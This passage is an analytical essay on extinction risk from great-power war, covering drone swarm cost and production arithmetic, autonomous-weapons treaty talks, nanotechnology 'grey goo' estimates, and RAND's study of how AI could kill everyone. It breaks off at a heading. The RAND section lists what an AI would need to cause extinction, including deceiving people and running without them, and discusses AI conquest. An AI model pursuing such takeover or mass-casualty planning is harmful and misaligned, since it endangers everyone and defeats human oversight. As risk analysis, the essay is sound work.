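In 2017, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them. In the film, a salesman claims that $25 million worth of the drones could kill half a city's people. Russell argued that such weapons are bound to become weapons of mass destruction, because nothing limits how many an attacker can send at once.

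Kallenborn tested this idea against three features that set weapons of mass destruction apart from conventional ones.

A drone swarm can grow large enough to pass any threshold for mass casualties. Its size depends mainly on how much information the drones can share and process.

Fully autonomous swarms raise a moral problem because they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow, then determine whether the person with the rifle was a soldier, a farmer or a wounded man who had stopped fighting.

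**Method.** Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons kill through radiation, poison or disease. Swarms use ordinary bullets and explosives, so they fail this test.

Kallenborn concluded that swarms are weapons of mass destruction if they are armed and fully autonomous, meaning that they move and choose targets by themselves. Movement matters because a weapon that moves by itself is hard to confine. A fixed gun turret that picks its own targets on the Antarctic sea ice threatens almost nobody, but one with wheels could drive to a research station.

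Size alone doesn't distinguish drone swarms from rifles, because enough rifles would also pass any threshold. But each rifle needs a soldier, who might refuse to fire. Kallenborn points out that one person can't follow thousands of drones at once, so a very large swarm would probably have to choose its own targets.

The moral argument depends on how well the software works, and computer vision has improved since 2020. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might eventually distinguish civilians from combatants better than frightened soldiers do. Such accuracy would weaken Kallenborn's case for the label, but it could also make the weapon more useful to a government that wanted to kill one group and spare another. Kallenborn warns that swarms could appeal to genocidal states because ethnic differences are often visible.

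He does not expect swarms to replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A deterrent has to work reliably, and researchers at Bard College had already counted 537 systems on the market for stopping aerial drones.

### Whether swarms can compete with existing weapons

Maas and colleagues examined cost and production and judged that swarms of robotic weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years.

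The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated the cost of a drone swarm attack. An attack that causes 100,000 casualties would need 200,000 drones and cost $40 million, assuming that each drone costs $100 to buy and another $100 to deliver, and that half of them succeed. An American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues, who used Aguirre's estimate, thought swarms would probably be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. But swarms need no uranium or plutonium, so a country without nuclear weapons might still want them.

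In 2019, the defence publisher Jane's forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. A confrontation between major powers could quickly change those numbers.

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 alone, more than 2,000 times the number of attack drones that Jane's had expected the whole world to buy in ten years. The argument about cost has held up better, although the ministry's budget works out at just under $600 per drone, six times Aguirre's figure. At that price, if only one drone in four caused a casualty and delivery again doubled the cost, 100,000 casualties would cost about $480 million.

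### Killing civilians with today's technology

Some analysts argue that mass killing by drone requires no new technology. Battlefield drones have to tell friend from enemy, ignore decoys and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, which is much harder than attacking any person they see. Drones can already map the inside of a building and recognise people there, so these analysts think the remaining work is to fit existing parts into a small, cheap machine.

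It is reasonable to assume, as the argument does, that a drone costs about $500 and that three-quarters of drones fail to reach their targets. The price is close to the Ukrainian ministry's figure, and Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research centre, reported in 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

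Its figure of about 80,000 drones per shipping container is much less realistic. That allows only about 0.8 litres for each drone, roughly the volume of a small reconnaissance drone in its launch tube, and leaves no room for launching equipment. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones hidden in trucks, but that operation involved 117 drones and took a year and a half to prepare.

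The price of autonomy is also uncertain. A person flies the $600 drone, while drones that can explore a building by themselves usually cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody has publicly shown that a disposable version of these would be cheap.

Even if swarms of robotic weapons work, a great power has little need for them. The United States, China and Russia can already destroy cities, and an army that wanted to kill the people of a besieged city could cut off their water and food. Swarms would do more to strengthen a weak state that wanted to threaten a strong one.

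### How many machines it would take

If each machine kills at most one person, then

machines needed = people targeted ÷ success rate per machine

The table uses Aguirre's success rate of 50% and a rate of 25%, which is within the Ukrainian range. The last two columns assume the 25% rate, a price of $600 and production of 20 million drones a year.

| Target | People | Machines at 50% | Machines at 25% | Cost | Time to build |
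|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large city | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | $2.4 billion | 10 weeks |
| The United States | 340 million | 680 million | 1.4 billion | $820 billion | 68 years |
| The world | 8.3 billion | 17 billion | 33 billion | $20 trillion | 1,660 years |

The figure of 20 million drones a year is a generous guess at what Ukraine, Russia and China could make together. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and was sending about 4,000 small attack drones to the front each day, or about 1.5 million a year. China publishes no comparable military figure, but it makes most of the world's civilian drones, and both Ukraine and Russia depend on Chinese parts. About 5 million civilian drones were sold worldwide in 2020.

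Present industry could therefore make enough drones to attack a city. Ukraine alone plans to buy more than 4 million a year, though it needs them at the front. Present production is far too low for an attack on the whole world, and also too low for one on a country the size of the United States. But the drones to attack a country that size would cost less than one year of American military spending, so money would not be the main obstacle for a great power that spent years building factories.

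All these numbers are rough. In Ukraine, a drone strike counts as a "success" if the drone reaches its target, even if it kills no one. A drone that explodes in a crowd could kill several people, so a surprise attack might need fewer machines in its first hour than the formula gives. After that, people would hide, and each death would take more machines than the one before.

### Factories that build factories

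To reach 33 billion drones, industry would have to grow much larger and keep running while the people who normally run it were dying. The robot-built factories that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect might grow fast enough. If production began at 20 million drones a year, the total would pass 33 billion in the eleventh year if production doubled annually, or within six years if it doubled every six months.

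The world could easily supply the electricity to fly the drones. If each drone had a 100-watt-hour battery, charging all of them once would take 3.3 terawatt-hours, about as much as the world generates in an hour. The batteries would be harder to provide, because their total capacity would be about three times that of all the lithium-ion batteries the world used in 2024. The drones would also need cameras, processors and more than 130 billion small motors, most of which contain magnets made from rare-earth metals. China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets, so most other countries would first have to build mines and refineries.

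The most automated factories today still depend on people. The Japanese company Fanuc uses robots to build other robots, and they can reportedly run for weeks without supervision. But people outside the factory mine the metal, make the chips and repair the power lines. A government that killed those people before machines could replace them all would soon have no spare parts. The replacements would also depend on each other, since a robot that repairs a power station needs spare parts from a factory that needs power.

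A weapon that killed everyone would require this whole economy to work without people, including in the attacker's own country. No state needs such an economy to win a war, but a state might build one to become rich and could later use it to make weapons. Rivals would probably notice thousands of new factories and have years to respond. They might bomb the factories or build their own, and building their own would leave the world with two such industries.

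### Searching for survivors

An attacker would need far fewer robots if something else had already killed most people. In the earlier epidemic calculation, a disease that spread very easily and killed 99% of its victims left about 83 million survivors. At a success rate of 25%, killing them would take about 330 million drones, which is sixteen years of production at 20 million a year instead of 1,660. If only 380,000 people survived, 1.5 million drones would be enough, and finding the survivors would be harder than making the drones.

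A drone that could spot people in a strip 200 metres wide while flying at 50 kilometres an hour would search 10 square kilometres an hour. The land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres, so searching it once would take 13.5 million hours of flight, or less than a day for a million drones.

Small drones usually fly for half an hour or less. If each launch site covered a square 20 kilometres across, the attacker would need about 340,000 sites, including sites in the Sahara and Siberia, each with electricity and a way to repair drones. Larger aircraft could search from fewer sites, but they cost far more and would still need smaller drones to search indoors.

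One search would also miss people. If each search found 90% of those still alive, and each person's chance of being found did not depend on having escaped before, ten searches would leave fewer than one survivor on average out of 8.3 billion. But the chances would not be independent, because people deep in a mine or in a submarine at sea would escape every search. People who knew about the searches would also learn when and where to hide. A machine that could wait years for them to come out would be more dangerous than a fast one, but it would need reliable power and repairs throughout.

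### Defences and the war in Ukraine

Jamming has been one of the main defences against drones in Ukraine. It blocks the radio link between a drone and its pilot or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. Both armies have responded with drones that trail many kilometres of thin optical fibre, which no radio signal can jam, and with software that guides the drone over the last stretch if the link fails. A fully autonomous drone would not need a link to a pilot.

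Interceptors can destroy drones that jamming doesn't stop. Ukraine uses small, fast drones to ram larger Russian ones at a fraction of the cost of a missile. Kallenborn lists machine guns, lasers, high-powered microwaves and rival swarms as other options. But an attacker can send more drones than these defences can handle. Kallenborn cites a computer model in which eight drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and hit it about four times, although jamming considerably reduced the number of hits.

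Shelter is cheaper and gives some protection against all small drones. Ukrainians have hung nets over roads near the front, and walls and closed doors can stop a small drone or make it use up its explosive getting in. Suppose that with warning, solid shelters and several kinds of interceptor, a city cut the drones' success rate from 25% to 1%. Killing a million people would then take 100 million drones instead of 4 million, or five years of the three countries' production instead of ten weeks. But people have to come out for food and water, so shelter would work for long only if someone could clear the streets of drones.

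The closest thing to a test of drone warfare against civilians has taken place in Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian forces. A UN commission of inquiry reported in May 2025 that Russian drones had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more in and around the city since the previous July. It concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to crimes against humanity. Many residents fled, but most of those who stayed survived the ten months.

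Having a person at the controls did not protect the victims of these attacks. The pilots could see by video that their targets were people on bicycles or at bus stops, and they attacked anyway. The attacks don't show what millions of autonomous drones would do in a single night, because Russia used a small part of its drone output there and each drone needed a pilot.

Drones are also much deadlier in some parts of Ukraine than in others. They have made it extremely dangerous for soldiers to move within many kilometres of the front, but people still go to work in Kyiv, which is beyond the range of small drones. Larger, long-range drones reach Kyiv, but they usually target fixed sites and cannot chase people through the streets.

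### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, according to a document from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025).

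Support for binding rules grew as the experts neared the end of their work. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from more than 40 to more than 70, according to the peace organisation WILPF. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations.

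The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Because the conference decides by consensus, any one of them could have blocked it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, attributes the talks' failure to Russian objections after an all-night session.

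Early on 21 November, the conference agreed that the parties would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The experts can recommend making it a binding protocol, but nobody has promised that it will become one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

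If the great powers did accept binding rules, the rules would legally apply in a war between them. A country must give a year's notice to leave the convention, and if it is fighting when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting stops. But much older laws already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, and a government willing to exterminate a population would be breaking those too.

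Great powers have also abandoned rules that got in the way of a useful weapon. In the 1930s, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first getting its crew to safety. Following this rule made submarines much less effective and much easier to sink. Germany accepted it in 1936 but dropped it early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia.

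Compliance would also be difficult to check. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn notes that full autonomy exists mainly in code. An inspector could count drones, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight.

Rules on robotic weapons could do more good before a war than during one. If they kept states from building large stockpiles of weapons designed to hunt people, an army that abandoned the rules in wartime would still have to build the weapons and learn to use them. To prevent such stockpiles, the rules would need to limit the number of small armed drones of every kind, including remotely piloted ones. The proposals in Geneva concern how a weapon chooses its targets, so a country could still build millions of piloted drones.

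## Nanotechnology

A drone attack on the whole world would need mines, chip plants and power stations that could run without people. Molecular manufacturing, proposed decades ago, would in theory shrink much of that industry to a machine the size of a desk. The technology does not exist, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible.

### Small materials and molecular factories

Today's nanotechnology is mostly chemistry and materials science at a very small scale. The US government's research programme defines it partly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its products include sunscreen particles, scratch-resistant coatings and the fatty droplets that carried genetic material in some COVID-19 vaccines. Some nanoparticles may be toxic, but they can't copy themselves.

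In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building products to an exact design, a few atoms at a time. Chemists usually mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler wanted tiny mechanical arms to hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points. He worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992).

Molecular manufacturing would need a great many robotic arms. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. At a million atoms a second, the speed Drexler expected, one arm would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram, while a trillion arms would need 14 hours. The first arms would therefore have to build more arms. This self-replication is the source of the two main dangers people see in the technology. The machines might multiply out of control, or their owners might use them to make weapons extremely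 fast.

### Machines that eat living things

Drexler warned in 1986 that self-copying machines could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario later called "grey goo". Robert Freitas calculated how fast this could happen in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He worked for Zyvex, a company that hoped to develop molecular manufacturing, so he had some reason to find the danger manageable.

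Living things would suit self-copying machines because they supply both carbon and energy. Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to digest them would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds, compared with at least 15 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed the copying, the descendants of one machine would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to carry the machines around the world from a single place, but about six hours if somebody released them in 10,000 places.

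Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules. At that rate, consuming the world's five trillion tonnes of living matter would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, and the Earth would warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. If it warmed by 4 °C, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun, about 500 times as much power as humanity uses. Then

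time = 5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

Faster machines would make the Earth hotter, and if they finished in about two weeks, the surface would reach the boiling point of water. But this result depends heavily on the assumed 100 megajoules of heat. If the machines released only a thousandth as much, they could complete their last doubling in about 17 minutes at the same temperature. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. Plants use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, which suggests that 100 is a reasonable guess for an early machine.

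Freitas also considered machines that would live on other materials:

| What the machines consume | What limits their speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | Waste heat | All consumed in about 20 months, with 4 °C of warming |
| Carbon dioxide, with sunlight for power | Carbon and sunlight | Sunlight blocked in about two days |
| Rock, with sunlight for power | Sunlight | Machines outweigh all living things after about 2.6 years |

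Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect all of these attacks early. This is least convincing for the machines that float in the air. Instruments could detect a 1% dimming of the sun, but the machines would block it completely only about three and a half hours later. Sensitive dust monitors might give more warning. Even for machines that eat living things, there would be less than 20 months to respond, because people would starve long before the last tree was gone.

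Early warning would also help only if defenders had a way to respond. Freitas proposed releasing microscopic nets against the airborne machines, in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Ralph Merkle maintained that such defences should be feasible but would take a lot of effort. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that such a shield would be extremely dangerous, since it might malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect. During a war, neither side would want the other's machines patrolling its air, so each would have to build its own shield and might mistake the other's for an attack.

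### Why a factory would not need free-living machines

Freitas thought machines that could consume the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take long, deliberate work. In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a molecular factory could be very productive without containing any machine that could survive outside it. Its arms would be fixed in place, and it would depend on purified chemicals and an outside power supply. The factory could make the parts for a second factory, but none of its arms could copy itself.

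Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could deliberately build free-living replicators, but only with great difficulty and for little benefit, and they wanted governments to ban such machines. Their claim of little benefit is persuasive for most military purposes, because a machine that eats everything would threaten the country that released it, as a contagious disease would. That danger would not deter a government that wanted a doomsday machine. A government might also wrongly believe that it could build replicators that would stop at the border.

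Drexler came to regret how much attention grey goo had received. He complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) that fear of it had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition between countries.

### How molecular factories could destabilise an arms race

Phoenix and Drexler thought the greater danger was the deliberate use of molecular manufacturing to make weapons of a more ordinary kind, because these would be easier to build and governments would want them. The physicist Mark Gubrud had made a similar case in 1997.

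Drexler calculated that a molecular factory could make its own weight in products in about 15 minutes. Even if it took a day, a one-kilogram factory that kept copying itself would grow to about 34 million tonnes in 35 days. That is roughly the weight of the 33 billion drones needed to attack everyone in the world, if each weighs a kilogram. The factories could then make the drones in another day, whereas today's industry would need more than 1,600 years. The factories would probably run short of energy or purified materials long before then, but even a much slower version would be far faster than any existing arms industry.

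Growth this fast would make small leads matter, such as a country's three-month head start over a rival that begins with an equal factory and doubles it at the same rate.

| Time for the factories to double | Advantage of the country that starts first |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% |
| 1 year | 19% |
| 1 month | 8 times the capacity |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times the capacity |

The lead would be temporary, because both countries would eventually run into the same limits on land and materials, but it would still be dangerous. The country ahead would have a few weeks in which it could win easily, and the country behind would have a strong reason to attack before the gap widened. This is an extreme form of Powell's commitment problem, since nearly the whole shift in power could happen between two rounds of talks.

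Arms control would also become harder. A country that destroys a nuclear warhead and dismantles the factories needs years to replace the warhead. With molecular factories, a country could scrap all its weapons in front of inspectors and rebuild them within weeks, so an agreement would have to limit the factories and what they could make. The same factories would make medicines and solar panels, which few countries would want to give up. Phoenix and Mike Treder argued in 2008 that rivals would find it much harder to track such weapons than nuclear ones, so they would know less about each other's strength.

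Leaders would have very little time to deal with any of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, quote Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy thought that if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The race might be slower than this, since new weapons would still need testing and soldiers would still need training. Molecular factories couldn't make plutonium for nuclear warheads, because they would rearrange atoms without changing one element into another. They might, however, make uranium enrichment plants cheaper. They could also mass-produce defences such as respirators, shelters and interceptors. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would benefit more, so a government might prepare for the worst.

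### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known critic of Drexler's idea. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a machine could not control a chemical reaction by holding just one atom, because the reaction also depends on the atoms around it. He said the machine would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky, because the atoms would cling to them.

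Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which assemble proteins, both bring molecules together without them. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley pointed out that enzymes work in water, and asked how anything like them could make materials that living things can't, such as crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would work without water, using machinery to move molecules into position. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the reaction the designer wanted.

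Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. The argument about reactions was harder to settle without experiments. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, using mechanical force alone. This showed that a machine can make and break some chemical bonds through mechanical positioning, but not that trillions of machines could do so quickly, with few errors, and build copies of themselves.

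The National Research Council addressed the question in a 2006 review requested by Congress. Its committee did not rule out molecular manufacturing, but found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and that there seemed to be no experiments supporting the predictions. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory in the laboratory. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* suggests that supporters took this as encouragement. But Drexler had published his detailed designs fourteen years earlier, so the lack of experiments was already a reason for doubt. Twenty years after the review, nobody has publicly demonstrated even a simple molecular factory of the kind he described.

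### What AI-designed proteins change

Drexler suggested in 1981 that designed proteins could be a first step towards molecular manufacturing, because living cells already use proteins as machines. At the time, nobody could reliably design a new protein. AI has since made this much easier. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting their shapes.

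Researchers have since moved from designing proteins' shapes to designing their functions. In February 2025, Baker's group reported using AI to design enzymes from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction. In May, a team led by Tanja Kortemme in San Francisco reported designed proteins that switch between two shapes, as many natural proteins do when they send signals. Both results are relevant to Drexler's first step because a machine needs parts that move and parts that make or break chemical bonds.

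They provide much less evidence about the steps after that. These proteins work in water and are much softer than the diamond-like materials Drexler had in mind. Each does one job, and researchers still have to make many designs in living cells and test them to find the few that work. A molecular factory would need thousands of different parts working together, and making Drexler's harder materials would require reactions that no known protein can perform. AI has made it easier to design the parts, but nobody has shown how to get from proteins to a machine that can build almost anything.

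Martin considers the possibility that an AI that could design proteins well enough to make a bioweapon might also be able to design a non-biological machine and use proteins as scaffolding to assemble it. If so, nanoweapons could arrive at about the same time as AI-designed bioweapons, rather than decades later. The results of 2025 make this slightly easier to imagine, but they don't include a non-biological machine.

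### Martin's assessment

Martin rates nanoweapons as "plausibly far worse than nuclear" weapons but thinks they are 10 to 30 years away. He thinks they would require highly creative new science and precise equipment that would be hard to automate. He saw no current drive to develop them, and he thinks governments might agree to limit them because they are frightening and less useful than advanced AI in general. He is unsure whether effective countermeasures would exist, but suspects the only good defence against self-replicating machines might be more of the same technology.

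Martin also expects this research to need AI close to superintelligence. That weakens the case for extinction through war, because by the time AI could invent such weapons, a misaligned AI might already be the greater danger. Nanoweapons would matter in a war between states only if an AI could solve a problem that chemists have failed to solve for forty years and still obeyed its government.

### The argument without nanotechnology

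If molecular manufacturing were never developed, the chance of a great-power war would hardly change. States would still fear a rival's lead in AI and have nuclear weapons, pathogens and drones to use on one another's populations. The absence of molecular manufacturing would mainly lower P(E | A, W, K), the chance that such a war leaves no survivors. Drones would need an industry to supply and repair them, but free-living replicators could in theory reach everyone without one. Mirror bacteria are the closest biological equivalent, and nobody can make those yet either.

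This effect could be large even if the technology is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that molecular manufacturing exists before a war in which great powers attack one another's populations. Suppose too that such a war would have a 20% chance of killing everyone with the technology and a 0.5% chance without it. The overall chance of extinction, given such a war, is then

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1.5%

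Without nanotechnology, the risk of human extinction from the war would be 0.5%. With these invented numbers, about two-thirds of the risk comes from weapons that have only a 5% chance of existing when the war begins.

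## Whether a war could kill everyone

Killing 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave 83 million alive, about as many as live in Germany. Killing 99.99% would leave 830,000, and killing 99.9999% would leave 8,300. Humanity would go extinct only if the war also killed those 8,300 or left them unable to survive.

The last few thousand people would also be much harder to kill than the first few billion, because the survivors would tend to be the most isolated people. Suppose there are four waves of attacks, hunger and disease, and each kills 99% of the people exposed to it. If everyone were equally exposed, 83 people would be left. But if a million people were so isolated that each wave killed only a tenth of them, about 656,000 people would be left, nearly all from that million.

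### The people hardest to reach

Fewer than 250 people live on Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with no airport, about a week by ship from Cape Town. About a thousand people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica. An American missile submarine carries about 150 people, makes its own air and water, and can stay at sea for two or three months before it runs short of food. Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in 2025, most of them in the Amazon, and these groups need nothing from the world economy. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its entire population, though most of the bunkers could shelter people for only days or weeks.

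None of these refuges is secure. Antarctic stations grow almost no food, submarines have to return to port, and uncontacted peoples have little immunity to outsiders' diseases. Isolation can also end with one mistake. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, Western Samoa let a ship from Auckland dock and lost more than a fifth of its people, while nearby American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no influenza deaths. COVID-19 reached a Chilean base in Antarctica within a year of the disease's discovery.

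But the refuges have different weaknesses. A failed harvest would barely affect a submarine crew until its food ran out, and a disease that needs human carriers might never reach a forest people who have no visitors. An attack that killed everyone would have to exploit all these weaknesses before any of the groups could recover.

### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they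 did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

They considered three methods: nuclear weapons, pathogens, and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). Most of their physical findings apply equally to a government, since a warhead does the same damage whoever launches it.

RAND's report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all farmland. Even if an attacker targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. A smaller amount could still starve billions of people, although humans, unlike dinosaurs, can store food.

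According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND also found that strict safeguards make it impossible "at present" for AI to start a nuclear war, but warned that this could change if governments let AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI broke in. This finding matters less for a war between great powers, in which people could order a nuclear attack themselves.

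The finding about survivors depends on the size of today's arsenals. Forethought also considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with present stockpiles, but much more likely if an industrial boom made them many times larger. A study in *The Lancet*, however, describes nuclear war as an extinction threat this century, though an unlikely one, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

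RAND was more worried about pathogens. In Scientific American, Vermeer says that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the attacker would have to seek them out. RAND could not determine whether such an attack was likely to cause extinction, but did not rule it out.

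Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, could make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND researchers as calling this "a true extinction threat", although they were unsure what AI would contribute.

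Releasing 300 million tonnes of gas would be a very strange way to wage war, because it would work slowly and kill the side that did it. It would also be hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. This release would be more than 20,000 times that amount. However, scientists might not be able to stop it if a great power protected the factories or a war had closed the monitoring stations.

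RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over key physical systems, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover the plan
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died

A government at war already has missiles, factories and people who will follow its orders, but it normally wouldn't want to kill everyone. It would also have trouble continuing the attack after its own society collapsed, unless its machines could run without people.

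The Sociable quotes the study's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that even such an actor would face great difficulties. This is strong evidence that a war fought with the weapons RAND considered would not cause extinction as a by-product. It is much weaker evidence against extinction from mirror bacteria or self-copying molecular machines, which could spread to isolated people on their own.

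### Conquest first, extinction later

The following month, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, published a rebuttal, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group objects that a superintelligent AI need not limit itself to three methods chosen by much less intelligent people. Its more important objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone they want to control. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI could take power in a similar way, helped by propaganda and hired workers, and then cause extinction by whatever means it liked.

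A reader of the rebuttal defended RAND for deliberately considering only methods that could kill everyone, and asked the critics to name one it had missed. The reader also pointed out that taking control does not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity. The reply was that a ruler with complete control would have no deadline, and could order one part of the population to kill another or get a few people to build a weapon under a false pretext.

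The reply is persuasive if the ruler wants everyone dead. People can hide from an attack that lasts a month, but few could hide for a century from a government that faced no opposition. A great power that won a world war and disarmed everyone else would have the same advantage, so its victory could remove many of the practical obstacles that RAND found. But even if its leaders exterminated a conquered nation, they would have no reason to exterminate their own.

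### When weapons are used together

RAND studied its three methods separately but recognised that an attacker might combine them. According to a passage of the study quoted by The Sociable, an engineered pathogen might not have to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons also hit the population centres that survived it.

How much worse a combination of disasters would be depends on who dies in each one. Suppose a disease alone would kill 90% of humanity, and a nuclear war and famine together would also kill 90%.

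| Whom the two disasters kill | Survivors of both |
|---|---|
| The same people | 830 million |
| People at random, independently | 83 million |
| Between them, everyone | None |

The bottom row is possible because 90% and 90% add up to more than 100%. Which row is closest to the truth depends on whether surviving one disaster makes a person more or less likely to survive the other.

In some ways the disasters would make each other worse. A war that destroyed hospitals and waterworks would make familiar diseases deadlier. Nearly all cholera patients recover if they get clean water with sugar and salts, but without treatment the disease can kill up to half of those who become severely ill. Hunger weakens resistance to infection, and most of the roughly one million people who died in the Irish famine of the 1840s died of disease rather than starvation. A country that imports its fertiliser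 could also have a poor harvest just when other countries had stopped selling it food.

In other ways, bombs and epidemics would overlap or interfere with each other. Both do the most harm in crowded cities, so many of their victims would be the same people. War would also cut much of the travel that spreads disease.

At the end of a typical season, the world has roughly 900 million tonnes of cereals in storage, enough to feed everyone for about six months. If a disease had already killed 90% of humanity, the same grain would feed the survivors for nearly five years, long enough to get through the worst of a nuclear winter. But fire and rats would destroy some of it, and much of the rest would be on a different continent from the people who needed it.

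The Americas after 1492 are the nearest historical example of such a combination. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that war, enslavement, hunger and imported diseases killed about 55 million indigenous people in a little over a century, or roughly 90% of the population. The survivors' descendants number in the tens of millions today. But some smaller peoples disappeared. Settlers cut the Beothuk of Newfoundland off from the coast where they fished, and the last known Beothuk died in 1829. A population can therefore survive losing 90% of its people to several causes at once, but a small group that loses its source of food can die out.

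### Island refuges

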